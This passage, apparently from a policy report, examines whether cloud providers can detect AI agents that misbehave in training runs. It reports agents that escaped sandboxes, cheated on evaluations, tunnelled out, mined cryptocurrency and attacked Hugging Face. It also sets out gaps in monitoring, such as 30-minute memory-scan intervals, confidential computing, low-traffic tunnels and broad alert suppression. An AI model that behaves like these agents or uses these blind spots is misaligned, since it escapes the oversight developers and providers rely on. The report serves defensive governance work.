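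An auditor could be independent of the developer and still see the transcripts. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, work on its premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited chains of thought and took no payment from OpenAI.

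The researchers' agreement covered only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration from July 7 to 13. It left out the May training runs, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's response, so they couldn't assess why staff had let the June run continue. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to calling the work independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse future access.

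METR had worked under similar conditions before the incident. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was published on June 26 (METR, 2026). METR had caught the model cheating on tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating on an evaluation was also a main goal of the Hugging Face attack, though Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity and an unreleased model did most of the rest. An outside evaluator had therefore published a relevant warning about two weeks before the attack, but it concerned a model's general behavior rather than any particular run.

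Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader. METR gets at least eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to talk to employees about confidential matters. The arrangement helped before the investigation had properly begun. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found its fourth incident in ones its own review had missed.

METR wants such investigations to become routine. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers left test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR thinks outside experts should lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and should be able to run the models and examine their training data.

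The public mostly depends on developers to disclose these incidents. Küsters thinks the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market. In the United States, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter about Meta's incident that called for federal testing standards and disclosure duties.

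An auditor who visits a few times a year won't catch an agent while it is misbehaving, but could ask which runs have no monitoring, who has the authority to stop one, and what happened after the last ten alerts. Those questions would have directly concerned OpenAI's weaknesses in May and June. If the cloud provider kept its own record of the warnings it sent a developer, an auditor could also check whether the developer was ignoring them.

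## What a provider can and cannot detect

The four positions differ on five questions: what providers can see, how well they have handled earlier kinds of abuse, which training runs they could reach, whether they can fairly police customers who are also their rivals, and what should follow an alert. What providers can see comes first, because a provider that can't tell an escaped agent from one doing legitimate work has no basis for acting.

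In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that providers already collected billing records and cluster-wide measurements, such as power use and traffic between machines, and that some also measured how busy individual chips were. Without the customer's code or logs, a provider has to infer what an agent is doing from this data, and each type of data is better for detecting some kinds of misbehavior than others.

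### Bills and account changes

Billing records show which machines a customer rented and for how long. Providers also log changes to the account, such as new machines, new access keys or wider permissions. These records would help most against an agent that obtained cloud credentials and used them to rent more computers. Criminals already exploit stolen access like this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that attacks on cloud and AI accounts have cost victims hundreds of thousands in fraudulent bills. Bills that large suggest unusual spending can continue for some time before anyone stops it.

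An agent that stays on machines the customer already rents may not change the bill. Outgoing data is a partial exception, because providers meter it and sometimes charge for it. Copying out a model the size of ROME would send about 60 gigabytes (30 billion parameters at two bytes each), which might stand out among sandboxes that mostly download software. A tunnel that carried only typed commands would use too little data to notice on a bill.

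### Network flows and domain lookups

A flow record lists the two addresses in a connection, the time, the duration and the amount of data. A domain lookup is a machine's request for the numerical address behind a name, such as a website's. Encryption hides what the two sides send each other, but the provider can still record the flow and usually the lookup. Privacy law also protects these records less than it protects content.

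AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* describes the alerts raised by GuardDuty, a threat-detection service. GuardDuty compares connections and domain lookups with lists of suspicious addresses, including ones associated with cryptocurrency or with servers that control hacked machines. It also compares each machine with its past behavior, and raises an alert if the machine contacts an unfamiliar port or sends an unusual amount of data. Other alerts cover port scanning, the use of Tor, and data secretly sent out through domain lookups.

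An agent that scanned other machines or contacted a well-known mining pool would have a good chance of triggering one of these alerts. A reverse tunnel to an address that isn't on any list might trigger only the alert for an unfamiliar port, which AWS rates as medium severity. The alerts for denial-of-service attacks, in which a machine floods a target with traffic, apply only to targets on the public internet, so they wouldn't cover an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server.

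The method is also harder to apply to agent training, because a sandbox that exists for only a few minutes has no past behavior to compare with. AWS warns that an alert may lack details about a machine if the customer has already shut it down. Its alerts based on flow records don't support IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses.

A bigger problem is that many sandboxes can share one machine. DeepSeek's platform runs nearly 19,000 a day on each computer. If a developer packed rented machines this tightly, the provider might know which machine had made a connection, but only the developer could identify the sandbox. If one sandbox probed another on the same machine, the traffic might never reach the provider's network.

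#### Reading the pattern of encrypted traffic

The size and timing of encrypted messages can reveal more than the addresses do. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that an eavesdropper could recognise particular agents from this information alone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, cites a benchmark in which classifiers identified the underlying model with 97.7% accuracy. But a provider needs to know whether the agent is misbehaving, which is harder to determine than which agent or model is running.

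Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested this more directly. They ran agents on 20 tasks and recorded the traffic from 3,114 attempts. Three of the tasks involved misuse: attacking a website, writing malicious code and evading a sandbox. They then tried 13 existing traffic-analysis methods, hiding the addresses so that the methods had to rely on features such as message size, direction and timing.

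All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but the test set contained 189 harmless attempts and only 20 malicious ones, so a program that labelled everything harmless would have been 90.4% accurate. One method had the same accuracy and caught only three of the malicious attempts. Another method, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17 and wrongly flagged two harmless attempts.

Four of the methods caught nearly all the website attacks but none of the attempts to write malicious code or evade a sandbox. Attacking a website involves scanning and other direct contact with the target, while the other two tasks produced traffic much like that of ordinary coding. Four other methods did fairly well on all three tasks, so the traffic did contain some evidence of sandbox evasion.

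It's unclear how well these results would carry over to training. The agents in Li and colleagues' experiment called a model over the network, and when the researchers removed those calls, the methods became about four percentage points worse at recognising the general type of task. In a training cluster, both the model and the sandboxes may be on the customer's machines, with thousands of attempts running at once. However, a provider would know the addresses that the researchers hid, and an unexpected address is often the best clue.

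### Scanning memory from beneath the machine

Google Cloud sells a service that looks inside a customer's virtual machine while it is running. Virtual Machine Threat Detection is part of the hypervisor, the virtualization layer beneath the customer's machine. According to Google Cloud, it works roughly like this:

1. The service reads the memory of the running virtual machine from outside, without pausing it or installing anything inside.
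2. It gathers information such as the names of programs, how much processor time each one uses, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of blocks of memory.
3. It compares the hashes with those of known mining programs. It also searches memory for patterns typical of mining, such as particular numbers that the calculations use.
4. If it finds a match, it sends the customer an alert and, where possible, names the program responsible.

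The service also checks for tampering with the core of the operating system, and at least once a day it searches a copy of the machine's disk for known malware.

Peacock introduced the Google service in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, noting that 86% of the hacked cloud machines in a company report had been used for mining. He described monitoring from the hypervisor as hard to tamper with. This would be valuable against an agent that took complete control of its virtual machine, because the agent could disable security software inside the machine but would still not control the hypervisor.

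An agent that installed a common mining program on an ordinary virtual machine could therefore trigger an alert even if it left no trace in the network records. But the service looks for known malicious software, and an escaped agent may not need any. SSH, the program behind ROME's tunnel, is a standard administrative tool, so finding it in memory does not show whether the developer wanted the connection.

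The scan schedule also suits long-lived servers better than sandboxes. Google Cloud scans a machine's memory just after the customer creates it and then every 30 minutes. If an agent ran a miner for five minutes at a random time, a regular scan would have about a one in six chance of happening while it ran. A virtual machine that lasted only ten minutes would normally get one scan, before the agent had done much.

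AWS couldn't offer a scanner like Google's without giving up a protection it advertises to customers. AWS says it built its Nitro System, the foundation of its virtual machines, with no mechanism for any person or system to read a customer's memory. It accepts that, as a result, its engineers sometimes can't investigate a fault on the affected machine and have to reproduce it on separate hardware.

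### Chip load and power

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a computer is running from outside signals, without reading its data. Much of the interest in it comes from people who want to enforce compute thresholds.

Training leaves physical signs that can help a provider detect it. Updating a model's weights takes a good deal of calculation that running a finished model doesn't. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate and exchange results, so network traffic and power use rise and fall in a regular pattern.

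Four recent experiments used different signals. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) needs only flow records from network switches. Its software puts any two chips that exchange data in the same group, then merges groups that occupy the same set of machines. It locates the end of each training step from bursts of traffic. Jiang, Ren and colleagues developed the method to find out why customers' training jobs were running slowly, and Huawei Cloud already uses it on a commercial platform.

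In a test on 2,880 chips, the software identified 19 training jobs from one minute of records, and the company's internal users confirmed the result. It also reconstructed the timing of the steps in a 1,024-chip job with less than 0.3% error. However, Jiang and colleagues assumed that chips in the same group were working on the same training job, and they weren't trying to catch training disguised as something else.

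*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) covers customers who hide what they are doing. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings a second from each chip, including its power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. In the hardest tests, the people disguising the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier. When the classifier had not seen a kind of disguise before, it caught between 43% and 87% of the runs, depending on the kind.

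Chip readings are useful only if the provider can trust them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the underlying operating system or the hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided relying on the chip's own readings by clamping a probe around its power cables. Using 930 five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that their classifier had not seen before. Disguising the training slowed it by 28% to 69%. But they tested only one chip, and a provider would have to install and protect many probes.

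A power meter for a whole building would be far cheaper. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed software that tracks the rhythm of training, about one cycle a second, even as it drifts. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Checking every five minutes at that rate would produce about three false alarms a day if nobody was training, so they also tested a way of combining the five-minute periods, which cut false alarms to about one per thousand days of monitoring.

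The power readings in this experiment came from a simulation in which a single job used 90% of the computing capacity. Readings from a data center with hundreds of customers would be much messier. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that their method detects a rhythm that other work, including some large batches of inference, can share.

Classifiers that perform well in a laboratory might not be accurate enough in practice. Heim and colleagues discussed earlier classifiers that were about 95% accurate, and thought a 5% error rate might still be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggested asking customers to declare what they were running, checking the declaration with a classifier, and having a person investigate doubtful cases.

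### Training and misbehavior are different things to detect

A perfect workload classifier would have correctly labelled ROME's servers "training" without revealing the tunnel, which used almost no power. Workload classification can help a government find undeclared training runs, but it mostly can't detect misbehavior by the agent inside a declared run.

Cryptocurrency mining is the main exception, because it keeps chips busy with a different calculation. Rahman and Tajdari included 36 mining runs in their data, and their classifier could tell non-AI work from training. A provider that knew certain chips were supposed to be training a model could treat a long stretch of mining on them as suspicious. Nobody has published how long ROME's agent mined or how many chips it used, so it's unclear whether this check would have worked.

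Reinforcement learning makes classification harder because agent training may look like ordinary inference during the long rollouts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that the distinction between training and inference may stop being reliable for regulators. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded several kinds of fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and Kimpson and colleagues left it out of their simulations.

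### What whole-machine rental and encryption hide

When a customer rents a whole physical machine, the provider runs no hypervisor on it, so a service like Google's, which scans from the hypervisor, can't work. The customer also controls the operating system that reads the chips' measurements, which violates one of Rahman and Tajdari's assumptions. The provider can still record traffic leaving the machine and measure the electricity going in.

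Ordinary encryption hides only part of a customer's activity from the provider. When a customer encrypts a disk with its own keys, Google Cloud's malware scanner can't search the disk, though it may still be able to scan the memory. When a customer encrypts its traffic, the provider can't read the contents but can still see the addresses, times and sizes. If the traffic first goes through a relay, the only address the provider sees may be the relay's.

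Confidential computing goes further by protecting data while a program is using it. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the provider can't obtain, so a scan from the hypervisor would yield only scrambled data. Google Cloud's service doesn't support these machines. A customer may choose them for good reasons, such as protecting model weights from theft, but this also removes the layer of monitoring that would be hardest for an agent to disable.

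The same technology can give a provider a different kind of evidence through attestation, in which the hardware produces a cryptographic proof of which software the machine started with. AWS says its customers can use this to prove to anyone that a machine is running only trusted software.

A developer could, for instance, prove that its sandbox machines had started with an agreed network filter and monitoring program. The provider would learn that the safeguards were in place without seeing what the agent was working on. But the proof wouldn't show that the safeguards had worked. If the approved filter had a flaw and an agent found it, the proof would still be valid. Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that nobody had yet fully tested these techniques in commercial use, and work on proving facts about training was less advanced than work on auditing finished models.

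### Why security research looks like an attack

Developers train and test agents on hacking tasks for legitimate reasons, such as finding software flaws before criminals do or measuring how dangerous a model is. An agent doing such a task scans for open ports, tries passwords and exploits weak programs, exactly as an attacker would. AWS's *GuardDuty finding types* rates a port sweep, in which one machine tries the same port on many others, as high severity whether a criminal or a researcher runs it.

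An attack and a security test differ mostly in whether there is permission, which a flow record doesn't show. In their experiment, Li and colleagues built the malicious tasks from Meta's public security benchmarks and from Juice Shop, a website made for people to practise attacking. A careful developer might run the same tasks to check whether its model was safe to release, and a detector trained on this data would flag that developer.

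AWS advises customers to check whether flagged activity was authorised. If it was, they can list trusted addresses or create a suppression rule, which hides a certain type of alert for a certain machine. This works well for a company that tests its own website once a month, but it's riskier for an AI developer, because an agent practising attacks is the most likely to attack the wrong target, as some did in Irregular's tests. A rule that hid alerts for all port scans by the test machine would hide scans that were part of a real attack as well as those in the exercise.

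It would be safer for the customer to tell the provider which addresses belong to an exercise. The provider could then ignore scans of those addresses and raise an alert about scans of any others. This might have exposed Anthropic's incidents much sooner. It would help less if the exercise ran entirely inside the customer's own machines, where the provider might see nothing until the agent got out.

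### How many alerts would be right?

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when the thing it looks for is rare. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs a day and five of them are dangerous. Its detector catches 90% of dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day:

true alerts = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alerts = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

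share of alerts that are right = 4.5 ÷ 104.5 ≈ 4%

The imaginary provider's staff would investigate about 23 alerts for every real problem they found. Deep Fingerprinting, the better method in Li and colleagues' experiment, had similar error rates, catching 85% of malicious attempts and wrongly flagging about 1% of harmless ones. Yet 17 of its 19 alerts (89%) were right, because nearly a tenth of the attempts in the test set were malicious. With the same error rates, only about 4% of the imaginary provider's alerts would be right.

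Information from customers can change the result more than a modest improvement in the detector would. The table compares some possibilities, again with invented numbers.

| What the provider knows | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the detector's output | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Customers' lists of permitted activity explain 90 of the 100 false alerts | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
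| The same lists also hide half of the dangerous jobs | 2.25 | 10 | 18% |
| Which 500 jobs are training agents with internet access; these include four of the five dangerous jobs, and the provider watches only them | 3.6 | 5 | 42% |

In the second row, customers have given the provider lists of their security exercises and the outside services their sandboxes use. In the third row, these lists are too broad. The staff have much less work than with no lists, but they miss more than half of the dangerous jobs and couldn't discover this from the alerts they still receive.

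The last row assumes the provider can identify the jobs most likely to go wrong. By watching only those jobs, it gives up the chance to catch one dangerous job in five but avoids 95 false alerts a day. Workload classification might eventually help identify them, but asking customers which machines run agents would be simpler and probably more accurate.

A second signal can also help. If the provider added an equally accurate detector whose mistakes were independent of the first's, and investigated only the jobs that both flagged, it would get about four true alerts and one false one, or roughly 80% correct. Real signals are rarely that independent. For example, an authorised port scan from a new machine could easily trigger both a scanning alert and an unusual-traffic alert. A network alert and the agent's own command log are a better pair, but the customer has the log.

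The customer therefore has to supply most of what would make the alerts reliable. A developer that wants help can share its list of permitted addresses and check its logs when an alert arrives. If a developer refuses or gives false answers, the provider is in the situation described in the first row of the table, unless the agent does something as blatant as attacking a stranger's computer.

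## The record against crypto mining and botnets

Hosting companies have dealt with crypto mining and botnets for years, and an alert about an AI agent would probably go to the same abuse teams. Their record is a rough guide to how they would handle dangerous behavior in a training run. They have become good at recognizing common mining programs, but they have been much less successful at stopping abuse before it gets expensive or keeping it from coming back.

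### Mining at someone else's expense

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by running enormous numbers of calculations on computers. They normally pay for the hardware and electricity themselves, but criminals look for machines that somebody else is paying for. They may break into a customer's cloud account, open new accounts with stolen credit cards, or sign up repeatedly for free trials. The owner of a hijacked account gets the bill, but the provider usually has to absorb the cost of a free trial or a disputed card payment.

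Cloud contracts are unusually clear about crypto mining. Google Cloud's terms of service forbid it, and Nebius and CoreWeave have similar rules. A provider that finds a mining program therefore rarely has to decide whether it is allowed, though it may need to find out who started it.

Google Cloud looks for mining in two stages, according to the terms of its *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*. Early alerts flag signs that someone has taken over an account, such as leaked credentials, a login through a service that hides the user's location, or sudden activity in a dormant account. Later alerts flag the mining itself, such as when a machine contacts an address that miners are known to use or Google's memory scanner recognises a mining program.

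Other detection tools run inside the customer's machine, where an intruder can switch them off. Trend Micro, a security company, examined mining malware aimed at Alibaba Cloud, whose virtual machines come with a security program installed. In one case, the program sent an alert but failed to remove the malware, which then disabled the program. In another, the malware uninstalled the program before it could send an alert. The malware also blocked incoming traffic from Alibaba's internal addresses. SonicWall's *Cryptojackers target servers running Alibaba Cloud* describes similar malware that turned off the provider's monitoring, shut down rival miners and scheduled itself to restart.

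An AI agent with full control of a virtual machine could do all of this too, which strengthens the case for watching from outside the machine.

The customer normally has to remove a miner and pay for the computing it uses. Trend Micro points out that automatic scaling, which rents more machines as demand rises, can increase the cost before the customer sees a bill. Peacock wrote that one attack could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars within days. He also cited a September 2022 Google report in which 65% of compromised cloud accounts had been used for mining.

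That percentage covers only the break-ins Google knew about. It shows that mining was a popular use of stolen accounts, but not what share of miners the providers caught, because nobody counted the ones that went undetected.

### Google's offer to pay for what it misses

If Google fails to detect a miner using a customer's machines, the customer can claim credits for the cost of those machines under Google's protection program, up to $1 million in any 12-month period. To qualify, the customer must subscribe to one of the two more expensive versions of Google's security service and follow a list of recommended precautions.

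The program gives Google a reason to find miners quickly, even when the customer would otherwise pay, because Google promises to refund customers for mining it fails to detect.

Under this promise, however, Google Cloud stops covering the costs once it has sent any of the early alerts, even a warning about leaked credentials that doesn't mention mining. The customer must also claim within 30 days of the start of the attack, so the victim of a miner that ran undetected for two months could receive no reimbursement.

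Google also limits the program to machines that its memory scanner supports. The program excludes Windows machines, confidential computing and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. Many AI developers manage their clusters with Kubernetes, so even a straightforward mining attack on a training cluster might fall outside the program.

ROME's mining would have been a difficult case for the program, which doesn't cover mining "initiated by the customer". Google would have had to decide whether that included mining by the customer's own model. Any similar promise about AI agents would raise the same question, because the customer always starts the training run and may have rewarded the behavior by accident.

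A provider could still borrow parts of the scheme. Customers who claim credits must help Google's engineers study the attack, for example by sharing the mining program and activity logs with confidential information removed. Developers could do the same after an agent gets past a provider's monitoring, which would give the provider examples it can't easily get otherwise. Refunds would be less useful because, if an agent breaks into another company, the wasted computing time is a small part of the damage and a credit to the developer doesn't help the victim.

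### Hijacked AI accounts

Criminals increasingly use stolen cloud access to run commercial AI models or sell others the use of them, a practice security companies call LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group described it in November 2026, drawing on investigations at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport.

Losses from LLMjacking build up much faster than losses from mining. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to mining from now on.

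The intruders usually begin with a stolen key or login, sometimes one a programmer has left in public code on GitHub. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several cases the intruders then switched on AI services the victim had never used. In one incident, they sent more than 500,000 requests to AI models in under eight hours. One resale business offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a single victim company paid almost $1 million for the computing.

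Some intruders also adapt to the provider's controls. Sugue describes one who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts while measuring the cost to the victim on the provider's billing pages, which were supposed to help the customer notice a problem.

Evidence from outside Google suggests that attempted attacks are common. Techzine reported that researchers at Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Because the decoys were set up to attract attacks, the count is a poor measure of how many real accounts criminals took over.

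LLMjacking is in some ways a better comparison for an escaped agent than mining is, because a thief using an AI model sends the same kind of request as an honest customer, while a miner performs a distinctive calculation. The provider has to notice that a customer is sending far too many requests or has never used the service before. Clues like these existed in the incidents Google investigated, and some victims still lost $1 million. Those incidents involved several cloud and AI providers, so the problem isn't confined to one company's abuse team.

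Much of the recommended protection is left to customers, who can cap their spending and limit what each key can do. A spending cap works whatever causes the spending, so it would also stop an agent that tried to rent a large number of extra machines. It wouldn't stop an agent from misusing the machines it already had. Some of Google Cloud's general advice on attacks is more relevant to that kind of misuse, such as watching for mass downloads and exports to unfamiliar accounts.

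### Disconnecting the botnets

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Criminals use botnets to send spam, spread malware and flood websites with traffic. The hijacked computers may belong to people all over the world, but a small number of servers often control them, and the criminals have to host those servers somewhere.

Anyone who wants a control server shut down can complain to the company that hosts it. If the company does nothing, the networks that connect it to the internet can cut the company off. Police or a large technology company can also ask a court for permission to seize the server or its domain name, the address the hijacked computers look up.

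#### McColo

McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included botnet operators and people distributing images of child sexual abuse. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that complaints to the company had little effect. The *Washington Post* then investigated, and McColo's two internet providers cut the company off because of the findings. McColo went offline on November 11, 2008, and six major botnets lost contact with their controllers.

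Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the lowest estimates probably came from networks that counted only the spam that got past their blocklists. Clayton confirmed the fall using records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, and found that spam from blocklisted addresses had fallen more than spam overall.

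McColo reconnected through another network for a few hours, and its botnets immediately resumed sending spam. After that network also cut it off, the criminals had to rebuild. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to return to its old level. Google's researchers thought the spammers were also learning to avoid attention, for instance by running their botnets below full capacity.

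Later disconnections didn't always work as well. When Real Host, a Latvian company linked to another large botnet, went offline in August 2009, spam fell by 38% but was back to normal within days, according to Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009).

Cutting off the hosting company McColo reduced spam for four months, but the case is a poor example of a provider policing its customers. McColo ignored the complaints it received, and the companies that connected it to the internet acted only after a newspaper investigated. If an AI cloud provider ignored warnings about its customers, someone else would have to notice and find a company willing to act.

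#### Seizures and sanctions

A more recent campaign against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks had even shorter-lived effects. Customers of these sites need no technical skill, and the attacks sometimes come from a botnet. Police seized 49 of the sites' domains in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023, with help from domain registrars and hosting companies. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results using visits to the seized sites, millions of attack records, and discussions among the sites' users.

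More than half of the sites seized in the first round came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second came back, typically within two days. The first round cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but the second had little effect. The overall reduction lasted six weeks at most. Some of the researchers had worked with the police on the operation, so they had no obvious reason to understate its success.

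The campaign did hurt individual businesses. The sites that returned under new names had 80–90% fewer visitors, and some operators gave up. Vu and colleagues also describe an earlier, much gentler British experiment. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for these services that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, but the effect disappeared soon after they stopped.

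Large cloud companies now help to lead operations of this kind. *Schlag gegen Hacker* (Tageblatt, 2026) reports that in June 2026, Microsoft and Germany's federal police disabled 200 servers behind two of the world's most widely used malware programs, cutting the criminals' access to 18,000 victims' computers. In September, Microsoft and Google took down a criminal marketplace that sold virtual machines (Cawley, 2026, *Microsoft, Google took down $66 million cybercrime marketplace that sold virtual machines*). The following month, Microsoft obtained a US court order to seize domains used by three phishing platforms, which had enabled more than 750 million messages to Microsoft's customers since January (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*).

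These operations show that rival providers and governments can work together against a common enemy. But Microsoft had a strong interest in stopping people who attacked its customers, which is different from looking for misconduct among its own paying customers.

Governments have also punished hosting companies that shelter criminals on purpose. In 2025, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sanctioned two Russian hosts, Zservers and Media Land, for serving ransomware gangs. Such a host may own few machines itself. Dutch police shut down one called MaxiDed in 2018, and researchers who studied its seized databases found that it got its servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies. An ordinary provider can therefore have criminals on its machines without dealing with them directly.

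### Do abuse reports work?

Seizures are rare and slow to arrange. Most enforcement starts with an email to a hosting company or a machine's owner, and researchers have run several experiments to test whether these emails help.

In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012), Vasek and Moore studied malware-spreading websites reported to the anti-malware group StopBadware over two months in late 2011. They sent detailed notices about some of the sites and none about others. Within a day, 32% of the sites with detailed notices were clean, compared with 13% of those with none. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%.

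Notices worked only when they described the malware in detail. A notice with a minimal description worked about as well as no notice, and a second notice from another source didn't help.

Who sends the notice may matter less than how detailed it is. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* describes a randomised experiment in which an individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation together sent 480 reports about infected websites. Detailed reports again led to more cleanups, but there was no evidence that recipients paid more attention to the better-known senders.

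These results are another reason for a cloud provider to put exact times in its alerts to AI developers, along with the machine and the outside address. Unlike any of the senders in these experiments, the provider can also suspend a customer who doesn't respond.

A newer and larger experiment had a more discouraging result. Stivala, De Stefano and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns*, studied PDF files that criminals had placed on other people's websites to lure readers into scams. In December 2022, the team split 17,685 affected sites into two equal groups and reported one group to the responsible companies up to three times. About 30% of the files on the reported sites disappeared within a month, compared with 6% on the others. But 97% of the reported sites later served harmful files that the team hadn't seen before.

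Some recipients had deleted only the few examples in the body of the email and ignored the full list attached. Most had apparently not fixed the weakness that let criminals upload files. A developer could easily make the same mistake by closing one sandbox but continuing a training run that rewards the dangerous behavior.

#### Why hosts leave so much to the customer

For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in 11 countries between August 2024 and June 2025. Almost all said they would remove phishing pages, malware or illegal material. Hosts that rented out virtual machines also responded to reports of port scanning and denial-of-service attacks. But they regarded weaknesses in a customer's own software as the customer's problem, even after being told about them.

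Their reasons were mostly practical. The services are cheap, and staff have too many reports to spend long on any one. One interviewee worked in a unit of about 50 people that served hundreds of thousands of clients. Changing a customer's code might also break the customer's website and leave the host legally responsible.

Most of the companies monitored their systems to keep the service running, and finding abuse was largely incidental. A hacked customer who used a normal amount of computing power could go unnoticed. "Our infrastructure does not care about phishing," one interviewee said. But the same person felt a duty to the wider internet, and a few companies acted without being asked because they didn't want their machines attacking anyone else's.

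A host that applied these habits to AI agents would act if an agent scanned a stranger's computer, but would leave a badly designed sandbox to the developer to fix. An agent that stayed within the customer's own machines might attract no attention.

Renting out AI chips differs from cheap web hosting. A provider whose customers each pay millions of dollars can afford to investigate an alert properly. In the interviews, companies that served large businesses or public bodies took security more seriously than those selling cheap, standard packages.

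#### Comparing one host with another

Measured abuse also differs between providers. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) compared hosting companies by how many of their internet addresses were linked to malware, spam, phishing and botnet control. Many of the most abused companies offered very cheap servers, which appeal to both honest and dishonest customers. Alibaba's US business was among the large companies with a lot of abuse.

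Such rankings need careful reading. Cloudflare was among the ten most abused companies for all four kinds of abuse, but it relays traffic between websites and their visitors, so some of the harmful material under its addresses may be on other companies' servers. Large companies also tend to have more abuse simply because they have more customers.

Researchers have to test a company directly to learn how much abuse it would notice on its own, because abuse totals don't measure this. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017), a study of hosts that put many websites on one server, mentions an earlier test in which most of a small group of hosts couldn't detect even basic attacks. Researchers could test AI cloud providers the same way, by renting machines and running a harmless program that behaves like an escaped agent.

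The 2022 study recommended that independent researchers track each host's rate of abuse, and that hosts stay below a fixed limit. Regulators couldn't sensibly set such a limit for AI agents yet, because nobody knows how many incidents occur. A provider that detected more incidents would also appear worse than one that didn't check for them.

### How similar is an escaped agent?

Mining is a relatively easy target for a provider because it has a known signature and an obvious victim, and it can cost the provider money. An agent that misbehaves in training shares only some of these features.

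| | Crypto mining by an intruder | An agent misbehaving in training |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The same programs and internet addresses turn up repeatedly | Familiar if the agent mines or scans, but often indistinguishable from ordinary work |
| Victim | The customer, who sees a larger bill, or the provider | The developer, a stranger, or nobody yet |
| Cost to the provider | High for free trials and stolen cards, low for hijacked accounts | Low unless the agent harms the provider or its other customers |
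| Who can fix the cause | The customer, by securing the account | The developer, by changing the sandbox or the training |

ROME makes the comparison look stronger than it is, because the agent happened to do something that providers already knew how to recognise. Providers had no similar signature for detecting the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another on a package server.

The lack of an obvious victim may be an even bigger difference. Customers complain about bills, and in 2008 anyone with an email account could see that spam was a problem. An agent that probes its developer's internal network gives outsiders nothing to complain about. The provider would have to find the problem itself, and most of the hosts in the interviews weren't set up to do that.

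The cost to the provider may matter less than it seems. Providers built detectors for mining even though customers often pay the bill, partly to sell them as security products and partly to reassure customers. AI developers might pay for a similar service if they saw escaped agents as a risk to their own business, as some probably have since the summer of 2026.

In other respects an escaped agent should be easier to deal with than a botnet. The provider knows which customer rented the machine, and that customer usually doesn't want to attack anyone. Spammers rebuilt their networks after McColo because spam was their living, whereas most developers would lose nothing if their agent behaved better. That the botnet takedowns had only short-lived effects is therefore weak evidence against alerting developers. The experiments with abuse reports are a closer comparison, because many of the recipients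 were victims too.

Those experiments also show how slowly an ordinary warning can work. Even with a detailed notice, about two-thirds of the infected websites in Vasek and Moore's study were still spreading malware a day later. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took only about three days to carry out their attack on Hugging Face. An email to an abuse address may be enough for an infected web page, but a provider that sees an agent attacking someone will need to reach a person who can stop the run that night.

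## Which training runs providers could reach

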